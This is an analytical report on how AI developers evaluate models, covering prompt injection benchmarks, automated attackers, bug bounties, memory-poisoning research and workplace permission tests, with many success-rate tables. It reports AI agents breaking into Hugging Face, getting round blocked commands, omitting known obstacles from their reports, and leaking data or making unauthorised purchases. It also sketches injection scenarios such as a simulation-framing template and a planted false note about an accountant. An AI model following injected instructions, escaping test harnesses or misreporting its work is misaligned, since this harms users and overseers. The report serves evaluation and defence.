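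Product surfaces also affect tests of dangerous capabilities. In Anthropic's biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams had serious operational problems, which the company attributed partly to particular product surfaces and tools, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A low score in such an exercise may therefore result from a poor interface, and a better interface could later raise it without any change to the model.

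### xAI, the Chinese developers and the company survey

VentureBeat left xAI and the Chinese developers out of its comparison, so the table has no rows for them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, included them in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to early June. For risk assessment, which concerns the testing that companies have actually done, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

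These grades can't replace the missing rows, because none of the index's risk assessment indicators counts injection tests by product. The indicators cover dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people, outside testing and bug bounties. Google DeepMind could therefore match Anthropic's grade without publishing any injection figures. The reviewers' comments on xAI also concern severe risks of this kind. They found no data on its models' ability to do AI research, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Alibaba Cloud got some credit for disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

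The institute also sent the companies a 34-question survey to fill gaps in the public material. Six questions were about outside testing before deployment and three were about internal use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and all four had an F or a D- for risk assessment, so the survey added little about the companies whose testing outsiders knew least about. Even if every company had replied, the survey would have revealed more about how companies use outside testers than about which connectors or agents they had tested.

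### How a test enters or leaves a card

Many tests are based on how a developer expects people to use a product. OpenAI's workplace tests, originally designed for ChatGPT Work, have the model use software for messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so the model can leak information by misreading its job, even if nobody attacks it. Every task can be completed safely. The Astra card also covers an OpenAI test in which users make harmful requests in chats where plugins connect the model to outside services and let it act. That test uses difficult examples from real conversations.

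A new feature can immediately widen the scope of testing. In July 2025 OpenAI combined a research tool, a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connectors to services such as Google Drive in one product, ChatGPT agent. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI built on the controls from its earlier browser agent and added safeguards for the terminal and for the larger number of users. The earlier agent had no terminal, so its tests could not have covered one.

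Developers also add tests after incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and hid a second target in the software that runs the test. A model that cannot solve its assigned problem can attack this software instead, but a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often it fails. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to imitate this test. It also cautions that the test has only two planted targets and uses unusually difficult hacking tasks, so a clean result is limited evidence of how a model behaves in other situations.

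Tests based on incidents, like other fixed tests, can miss a slightly different failure. OpenAI gives an example in the same card. Its staff had noticed agents belonging to one user communicating with each other inside Codex, but none of the new tests of communication between agents measured this.

OpenAI drops tests from the card mainly when models get too good at them. The Astra card no longer includes the "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" injection tests because recent models saturate them, scoring so close to perfect that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. OpenAI replaced them with attacks written by GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and with Gray Swan's set. There is a good case for replacing old tests, since serious attackers may no longer use the attacks in them.

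But a saturated test can still show that a model has got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on the connectors test in April, below its predecessor's 0.998. OpenAI accepts this reasoning elsewhere. It reruns old jailbreaks to check that they still fail, and it kept publishing older versions of its health benchmark "for completeness" although it thinks one of them is close to its ceiling. It could have kept publishing a connectors score for the same reason. OpenAI may well still run the old test internally, but customers lost the only injection score specific to connectors. The new overall score from GPT-Red averages across attacks and has no separate figure for them.

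The replacements may not last long either. Astra scored 99.99% on GPT-Red's direct attacks, and OpenAI already calls that test saturated too.

Cards can also change without an explanation. The section on obeying restrictions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, keeps the tests of blocked commands and warnings from September's Astra card but not the one with the hidden prize. It also has a test called "Blocker Deception" where the Astra card had "Coding Deception", as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). This change may have been useful, since a developer that kept only its old tests might have missed a later finding. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found both new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, though they did about as well as Astra on most other alignment tests.

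A card can change after it is published. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September, correcting health scores that a faulty setup had distorted and rerunning several alignment tests in updated versions. In the updated version of one test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 7.3% of runs, up from 5%. Because the test was different, the increase can't show that the model had changed. Anyone comparing two cards has to check that both used the same version of a test.

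### What OpenAI tested again for dots

OpenAI launched dots 26 days after releasing Astra, the model that powers them. A dot handles recurring work and follows up by email, text message and Slack, often handing jobs to other agents. When testing dots, OpenAI focused on behaviour that running constantly might change, and carried over the Astra results that it regarded as facts about the model.

OpenAI tested a dot against malicious incoming email in two ways. In each of 100 runs, it sent the dot 500 simulated emails, about a third of them attacks by GPT-Red meant to make the dot forward mail, disclose private information or redirect payments. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on how the dot had responded to the previous draft. The attacker had information about the dot's tools and its confirmation policy, the rules on when it must ask the user before acting.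 No attack succeeded in either test.

Human testers did better than the automated attacker. They posed as colleagues, marketplace websites and other agents, and their early attempts exposed problems with how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. It launched with some known vulnerabilities, arguing that attacks were often hard to repeat and typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several surfaces. By that account, owners who tell their assistant never to ask them questions may be more exposed.

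OpenAI also reran its obedience and honesty tests with different budgets of simulated time, which in some tests ranged from four minutes to a year. The model was given a clock and a way to wait. Its behaviour changed little. OpenAI notes that the model used less simulated time on its tasks at the one-year setting, so a slightly better score there may only mean that it tried less.

One new test changed the user's permission or the scope of the job halfway through a task, to see whether the dot would stop doing what it was no longer allowed to do. It had only 49 episodes, so one more failure would lower the pass rate by about two percentage points. Another new test gave the dot misleading notifications that encouraged it to draw unsupported conclusions or take inappropriate actions. OpenAI also tested Auto-review, the second model that blocks unsafe commands, on records of its own employees'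 dots. It edited some records so that an action was forbidden, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it, and checked whether Auto-review detected the violation.

OpenAI relied on Astra's existing results for biological and hacking ability. It checked only that misuse safeguards blocked about as many dangerous cyber requests in dots as in Codex. Reusing the results seems reasonable for hacking, since Astra already had the top rating, Critical, and a new test could not have raised it. The case for reusing them is weaker for biology, where Astra's rating was High. An agent that works for days and delegates to others might in principle achieve more than the same model in a short session, and the dots appendix has no test of that.

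### Memory across sessions

None of the four developers in VentureBeat's comparison had published a test of memory. Neither the Astra card's robustness chapter nor its appendix on dots has a test in which an attacker plants something in one session and the testers look for the effect in a later one. OpenAI (2025) had already listed memory among the tools of its o3 and o4-mini models in April of that year.

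In the missing test, testers would let the assistant read the email with the false note about the accountant, then close the session and open another in which the owner asks it to send the payroll to her accountant. They would then check where the file went. They would need to repeat this with different delays and with other notes stored in between, because a planted note could get lost among the others or turn up in an unrelated task.

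OpenAI came closest to this with a test of chained tasks for dots. A dot did one task, then five or ten related ones, then a final one, all in the same working environment. Its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer them from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found no severe violations, but the share of runs with moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten. The test involved no attacker, so it doesn't show how dots handle planted notes. But if a longer history makes an agent worse at keeping its tasks separate, that is a reason to test what it remembers from week to week.

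Another part of the Astra card reports OpenAI's test of "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations when a user may be planning violence or self-harm. The test covers the information OpenAI's safeguards keep about a user, not what an attacker could make the assistant store in its memory.

### Single prompts and whole conversations

The tests reported in a card can cover the right product but still be too short. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. In one of its examples, described by Business Standard, a user asks for help with a romance scam but presents it bit by bit as an effort to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless on its own, so the plan is clear only from the whole conversation.

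Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so that each conversation can develop differently. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives any inappropriate reply. Anthropic also wants developers to count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusals without helping people who needed it.

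OpenAI had already adopted part of this approach. The Astra card reports jailbreak tests in which the attacker adjusts its strategy over several turns, and mental health tests with simulated users. But it scores the mental health tests by the share of the model's replies that are safe. A model that gave one dangerous reply out of twenty in a conversation would score 95% by this method and fail by Anthropic's. Neither method is wrong, but a reader who didn't know which one a company had used could badly misjudge the result.

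The paper's distinction between observing behaviour and testing what causes it also helps in reading the dots appendix. OpenAI gave the same model different amounts of simulated time, so it could reasonably attribute any difference to the time. But when it compared dots with Codex on workplace tasks, it also changed the confirmation policy and that policy's priority over other instructions. The two products had similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour, but the comparison can't show which of these changes mattered.

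Anthropic also warns that AI models used as graders may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. OpenAI had a minor grading problem with dots, when manual review showed that two apparent violations in its reruns were false alarms. Checking a few alarms by hand is easy, but it does not find violations that the grader missed.

### How long outside testers had

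Longer conversations and delayed effects take time to test, and outside testers have often had little of it. miclchen compiled the known periods with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. They cover only cases where someone published a figure:

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
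| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of these periods were for tests of dangerous capabilities or alignment. A team that attacked GPT-5 with prompt injections had two weeks. The periods exclude the developer's own testing, which can start much earlier. Some testers worked on a different version from the one customers later got.

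The European Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the periods in the table is that long, though several of these models came out before the Code was published in July 2025. Lack of time can also leave an assessment out of a card. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

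## Tests of prompt injection

Every test of prompt injection has the same five parts: a task from an honest user, untrusted content the model reads during the task, an attacker's goal, a check of whether the attacker achieved it, and a count of attempts. Testers define these parts so differently that, with safeguards off, 0.19% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in one test and 31.5% in another.

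### How a test is built

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. One of the 41 scenarios resembles the mail assistant described earlier. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking mail as read is a normal part of the job, so the harmful step is hard to spot.

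The organisers wrote most of the conversation in advance and left one gap for the attacker to fill. The attacker could see the earlier turns and knew which tool call would count as a success. Someone attacking a stranger's assistant would rarely know either. But the model had only one turn in which to make that call, so the attacker couldn't build up to the request over several exchanges.

In most scenarios, the organisers counted an attack as successful only if it passed two checks. A program looked for the harmful tool call, and a judge scored the model's final reply against written criteria, including whether the reply hid what had happened. Requiring both makes the success rates much lower, although a harmful action can hurt the user even if the reply reveals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts passed both checks. The published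 rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.5%. Only about a quarter of its harmful actions also passed the second check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in the competition could try an attack and read the model's answer before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, but Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, which gives an overall success rate of about 3%. Dividing by submitted attacks would give about 13%.

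In browser tests, a model that got lost before it reached the poisoned page would look robust even though it never saw the attack. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore counted only the injections that the model had viewed. It later switched to environments chosen so that the model always sees the attack.

A developer could get a perfect score by blocking everything, so testers also need to measure how often the defences interrupt legitimate work. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards in early 2026, the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 rose from one to three out of 389, but false alarms in real traffic fell to a fifteenth of their previous level.

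### Fixed sets, automated attackers and people

Fixed sets of attacks are easy to rerun, and the same attacks can be used to test every model. Gray Swan builds its sets from competition entries and favours attacks that worked on several models. One of these sets, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, was built from a 2025 competition. Anthropic stopped reporting results on it in 2026 because Claude models had come close to the best possible score. The replacement covers coding and computer use as well as tool use, and has 28 scenarios and, in the version Anthropic uses, 1,130 attacks.

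Gray Swan kept the older benchmark's scenarios from developers, which made it harder to train a model to pass. Opus 4.6 did worse on the benchmark when it reasoned at length before acting. An attacker had a 21.7% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, against 14.8% without the extra reasoning. Anthropic saw the opposite pattern in earlier models, but couldn't find out what had changed because it couldn't examine the test cases.

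Automated attackers write new attacks and improve them based on the results. OpenAI uses one, an AI agent called GPT-Red, both to train its models and to test them. In training, the model practises resisting GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. This risks teaching the model the habits of the attacker that will later test it. For its tests of known jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. It describes no such precaution for its injection tests with GPT-Red, though it had Gray Swan run separate injection tests.

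Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Anthropic typically gives it 200 attempts at each scenario. Calling Shade "adaptive" can overstate how closely its attacks are tailored to the model being tested. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Sonnet 5, Shade had already adapted to the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models rather than Sonnet 5.

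Bug bounties test models against people who can adapt their attacks and have a prize to motivate them. For the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week bug bounty with 11 new scenarios. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and each could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so they could not raise the count by repeating an attack that worked. Attackers succeeded in 0.19% of attempts against each of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%.

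Results from human attackers are harder to repeat because they depend on who takes part and what interests them. In the 464-person competition, a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and participants could see what worked on one model and try it on another. However, most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

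Automated attackers can also miss things that people find, as OpenAI's tests of its always-on agents showed.

### One attempt and many attempts

Testers often report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in several tries. If each try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, then the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

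1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula gave the 64% for twenty malicious emails in the earlier example, but it works badly on real test results.

Anthropic used Shade to test Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface ("computer use" in its system cards). With extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, since the chance of all 200 failing would be 0.822^200, or about 1 in 10^17. The system card reports a success rate of 78.6% for 200 attempts, well below that prediction.

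The formula fails because it uses the same value of p for every scenario. All of the 200-attempt percentages in this test are multiples of 1/14, and Anthropic later gave 14 as the number of cases, so 78.6% almost certainly means Shade broke 11 scenarios and failed in three. If the 11 had an average success rate of about 22.7% per attempt and the other three had a rate of zero, the overall average would be 17.8%. More attempts would not have helped Shade much, since it had already broken every scenario it could break easily.

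The correct method is to apply the formula to each scenario separately and then average the results. If the attempts are independent, using the average p instead can only overstate the attacker's chances, especially when the scenarios differ a lot. Attempts may also fail together, for example when an attacker uses all 200 attempts to refine an idea that will never work in that scenario.

The three unbroken scenarios may still be vulnerable. An attack with a 1% chance of working in one of them would fail 200 times in a row about 13% of the time. Another attacker might also find an approach that Shade never tried.

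In the same test, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the attacker still broke eight of the 14 scenarios (57.1%) within 200 attempts. The safeguards would therefore have spared about half the victims of someone who sends one malicious message each to thousands of assistants, but would have helped much less against a patient attacker with one particular target.

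Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a more extreme case. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts in a graphical interface, or about 15 times. All of the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, whereas the formula would have predicted at least one success in about two thirds of them. About one attempt in 13 worked in that scenario, so the 0.54% average would greatly understate the risk to a customer whose product resembled it.

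The formula is more accurate for few attempts than for many. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives a fairly close 38% for ten attempts, but 99% for 100, well above the measured 63%.

Those three figures were later superseded. Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors in the benchmark, and Anthropic dropped the attacks typed directly by a malicious user. The next card reports a rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts for the same Opus 4.5 model without extended thinking.

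### Why the results do not form a ranking

The table lists the main results and the test conditions. "Browser" means Anthropic's test with 129 web environments, in which professional attackers had ten attempts at each. Success against a scenario means at least one attempt worked.

| Model and test | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Success against scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | Not stated | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
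| Claude Opus 4.6, Shade, graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, bug bounty | Off | 0.19% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Off | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | On | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Off | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | On | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | Off | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
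| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | Unknown | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | Not stated | Not stated | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | On | Not stated | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red indirect attacks | Not stated | 0.21% | Not stated |

Ranking the results in this table by percentage would be misleading. The two results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards differ by a factor of more than 160, and the main reason seems to be the attacks. In the bounty, Anthropic counted every valid attempt, including people's clumsy first ones. In the browser test, it used environments chosen to contain high-quality attacks that the model was sure to see. The tasks also differed, and the bounty had no browser category.

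The same model can also get a different result when the set of attacks changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first months of 2026 and in April, while Anthropic used 1,130 from the first quarter. The safeguards may also have differed, since Anthropic tested rival models through their public services and couldn't know what protections were running.

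Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are hard to compare because Opus 5 faced the smaller set without safeguards, while Astra faced the larger set with safeguards. Opus 5 may well be more robust, but neither card includes a test of both models under the same conditions.

The two figures for Astra are also easy to misread, because OpenAI counts each query separately while Gray Swan allows 15 attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, whereas Gray Swan's figure is an 8.5% chance of failure. The number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If Astra failed 0.21% of the time on each of 15 independent attempts, its chance of failing at least once would be about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks seem to have been harder for it. The comparison figure for GPT-Red's attacks, evidently Sol's, is 96.23%. The same calculation gives Sol about a 44% chance of failure,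 well above Gray Swan's estimate of 27.0%, so no single conversion between the two companies' scores works for both models.

VentureBeat correctly reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in coding and 78.6% in a graphical interface, but it described this as moving the "same attack" from one to the other. The tests used different scenarios, and Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker in the graphical interface because the previous one had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5. Some of the gap therefore comes from the attacker rather than the product.

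Comparisons are more reliable when models take the same test. Astra and Sol were both tested against OpenAI's 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, and attackers were about a third as likely to succeed against Astra as against Sol. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were also tested in the same browser environments, with the same number of attempts. A customer choosing between two suppliers would need both products put through the same test, preferably by someone who works for neither supplier.

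### Attacks made for an older model

A test that uses the same attacks on two models can favour one of them if the attackers developed those attacks on the other. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, showed how large this effect can be in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). It tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks with planted attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute then worked with British government testers to write attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

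The institute had developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so their success wasn't just luck. A company that had run only the existing attacks could have accurately reported that attackers failed about nine times in ten. When the institute repeated attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula would again have predicted nearly 100%.

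Anthropic's newer cards contain similar jumps. Attacks using the first version of Shade had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in a graphical interface, which alone might have suggested that the problem was solved. With the stronger version, attackers succeeded on 28.0% of first attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The success rate against Opus 4.6 also rose from 0% to 78.6%.

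The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic trained Shade partly against Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the coding test. Shade then broke all 40 scenarios when that model ran without extended thinking. Anthropic warned that this result was not comparable with those of models Shade had not been trained against.

For the same reason, readers can't tell from Anthropic's cards whether its models became more vulnerable to prompt injection in coding during 2026. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score against Shade in February, while Shade later broke 23 of 40 scenarios with Opus 4.8. But the attacker had changed along with the model, since the later version of Shade had trained on Sonnet 4.6, which does not appear in the February results. Anthropic would have to run the newer Shade on Opus 4.6 to separate the two effects.

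To study how attacks carry over from one model to another, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Attackers find most of their successes on weak models, so a fixed test set sampled from those successes will contain many attacks that a strong model can easily resist.

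A set can still contain dangerous attacks. In one family of near-identical attacks, the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation with special controls. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with a template like that needs little knowledge of the product. Developers can train against a known template, but a low success rate for it afterward is mostly evidence that they fixed that particular template.

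Training may also affect the comparisons. The competition's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, to support research on robustness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all took part. That seems a sensible use of the data, but a developer that trains on these attacks has an advantage over developers that took no part when tests are built from similar ones.

### An injection through a connector

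When a mail assistant opens a stranger's email, the text reaches the model as the result of a tool call. If the model follows instructions in the email, it writes another tool call, such as one that forwards a payroll file, and the connector runs that call with the mailbox owner's permissions.

The US institute's test covered much of this path. The agent worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and stored files. The success rate on this kind of task rose from 11% to 81%, but the model is now two years old, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. In the 464-person competition, which used models from 2025, attackers succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents using tools such as email and shopping services, compared with 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on coding agents may have succeeded less often because the tasks,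 which were based on real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training.

Both tests simulated the outside services. In the competition, an AI model or prepared text supplied the tools' replies. That is enough to test whether the model being tested follows the attacker's instructions, but a real mail service might reject the forwarding request or allow something the simulation left out. To find out whether the payroll file would leave the company, a developer has to test the connector with the permissions that customers will grant.

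Developers can add defences where tool results reach the model and where the model makes tool calls. Anthropic runs what it calls probes on incoming tool results, to flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In some products it also offers "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. When both defences are in use, an attack has to get past both. If each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, one attack in a hundred would get through. But they might miss the same attacks, in which case the second defence would add little.

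The measured benefit of safeguards against prompt injection varies a lot by product. In the browser, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. In a graphical interface, where Anthropic tested probes alone, the rate fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios the attacker broke rose from seven to eight. The difference might come from the second layer of safeguards in the browser test or from the type of interface. A supplier that adds "Anthropic's safeguards" to a mail connector therefore can't assume they will work as well as they did in the browser.

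### An injection through memory

An attack through memory takes more steps, and the harm comes in a later session. The assistant must first store the false note about the accountant. When the owner later asks it to send the payroll, it must retrieve the note and act on it. If the chances of these steps are s, r and a, the chance of harm is s × r × a. With invented values of 5%, 60% and 80%, that is 2.4%.

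A test that ended with the first session would record no harm, because no file had moved. But once the note was in memory, the attacker would not need to send anything more. Every later payroll request would carry a risk of r × a, or 48% in this example, until someone deleted the note. Testers therefore have to inspect what the assistant stored as well as what it did. The competition could not have caught such an attack because its tests were single-turn.

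Researchers have tested parts of this chain. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) skipped the first step by placing malicious records directly in the memories or reference collections of three kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although less than 0.1% of the records were malicious. The agents' ordinary performance hardly changed, so an owner who judged the assistant by its everyday work would have had no reason to suspect anything. The attack relied on the later request containing a particular trigger phrase, so an attacker who wanted the firm's payroll would have to get the owner to use that phrase.

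Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* that an attacker may not need direct access to an agent's memory. Their attacker was an ordinary user of an agent that kept one memory for all its users, and planted records just by talking to it. The agents tested stored most of the planted records, and these often led to wrong answers for another user later.

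Neither experiment matches the mail assistant exactly. The assistant's memory belongs to one owner, and an attacker can reach it only through text that the assistant reads for her. A current model might also be less willing to store a stranger's claim than the older models in these studies. Still, the experiments suggest that the later steps would do little to stop an attack, so the first step, storing the note, deserves the most testing. Developers could measure how often it happens with fairly little effort by sending an assistant many emails that contain false facts and then reading its memory.

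### Whether robustness is improving

Developers have good evidence that their newer models resist injection better. From Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the success rate of injections without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser, from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 7.14% to 0.54% in a graphical interface. OpenAI reports a similar change from Sol to Astra. In one of its tests, a browsing agent came across a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour.

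Developers also argue that their tests exaggerate the danger. Attackers in the tests often know the scenario in advance and get hundreds of attempts. A real attacker usually knows neither the user's task nor the available tools, and might raise an alarm by failing repeatedly. Anthropic made this point about the 78.6% result, which came from a simplified setting where the model was certain to come across the injected text. This is a fair reason not to treat 78.6% as a forecast for customers.

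More capable models are not automatically more robust. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness and scores on a difficult science test, and it could have been chance because the sample was only 13 models. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against the more powerful Mythos 5. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is, so robustness could stop improving, or get worse, in a particular release.

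The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a bolder conclusion from the result of zero successful attacks in 129 environments. The result is impressive, but a product with a true failure rate of 2% per environment would still get through all 129 without a failure about 7% of the time. The result also applies only with auto mode on. In the coding test with probes alone, the attacker still succeeded in four of 40 scenarios. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

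Critics' more basic objection to fixed tests is that the attacks were finished before the defence existed, while a real attacker can study the defence and look for a way round it. Dziemian and colleagues point to research in which new adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. They plan to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models, so that the attacks stay current. Anthropic itself warns in several cards that fixed sets can give a false sense of security.

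This objection applies to much of the evidence for Opus 5. The 1,130 Gray Swan attacks date from the first quarter of 2026, months before the model's release in July, and the version of Shade in the coding test had practised on earlier models. In the bug bounty, people would attack the new model directly, but Anthropic was still setting it up when it published the card. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is probably real, since both models faced the same attacks in the browser and the gap is very large. It is much less certain how much of that improvement would remain after a few weeks of attacks written specifically for Opus 5, given what happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

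## Tests of how agents use permissions and handle private data

An AI assistant can leak a payroll file even when nobody is attacking the assistant. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks her assistant to send the March payroll to Sam. Her files include a draft and a final version, and her contacts include Sam the accountant and Sam the stationery supplier. The assistant can open every file and write to either Sam. It could safely resolve the request by checking who received the February payroll or by asking her. If it guesses instead, it may send the payroll to the stationery supplier.

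Tests of how an agent uses permissions and handles private data give it an ambiguous request, more access than the task needs and at least one safe way to finish. Testers grade what the agent did, so an agent that sends a file to the wrong person gets no credit for a confident final message. These tests measure how well the model uses the authority its user gave it, whereas prompt injection tests measure whether it obeys instructions from someone else.

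### OpenAI's workplace tests

OpenAI ran its workplace tests on GPT-6 Astra and three older models, with and without a confirmation policy. The policy, a set of instructions that customers get by default, requires the user's approval for steps such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. The table shows the rate of unintended outcomes for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Type of outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
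|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

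Sol's 38.0% for transactions is about twice its overall rate, so it can't be a share of all the tasks. OpenAI evidently counts each type of outcome only on tasks where it could occur. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and Sol's would have been worse with more shopping tasks in the set.

The policy worked best on purchases. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths but its data exfiltration by less than two fifths. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna also improved much more on transactions than on leaks. A likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious stopping point, just before the agent pays, whereas a leak can look like ordinary work. For example, an agent may attach the wrong file to an email the user asked for without recognising this as a disclosure, in which case a rule about asking first doesn't help.

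The policy made no detectable difference to Astra's leaks. The rise from 4.3% to 4.5% amounts to about one extra leak in 500 runs, which is too few to mean much. Even without the policy, Astra had a lower overall rate than any of the older models had with it. OpenAI's training seems to have achieved more than its instructions did. The remaining problems are mostly money and data going where they shouldn't.

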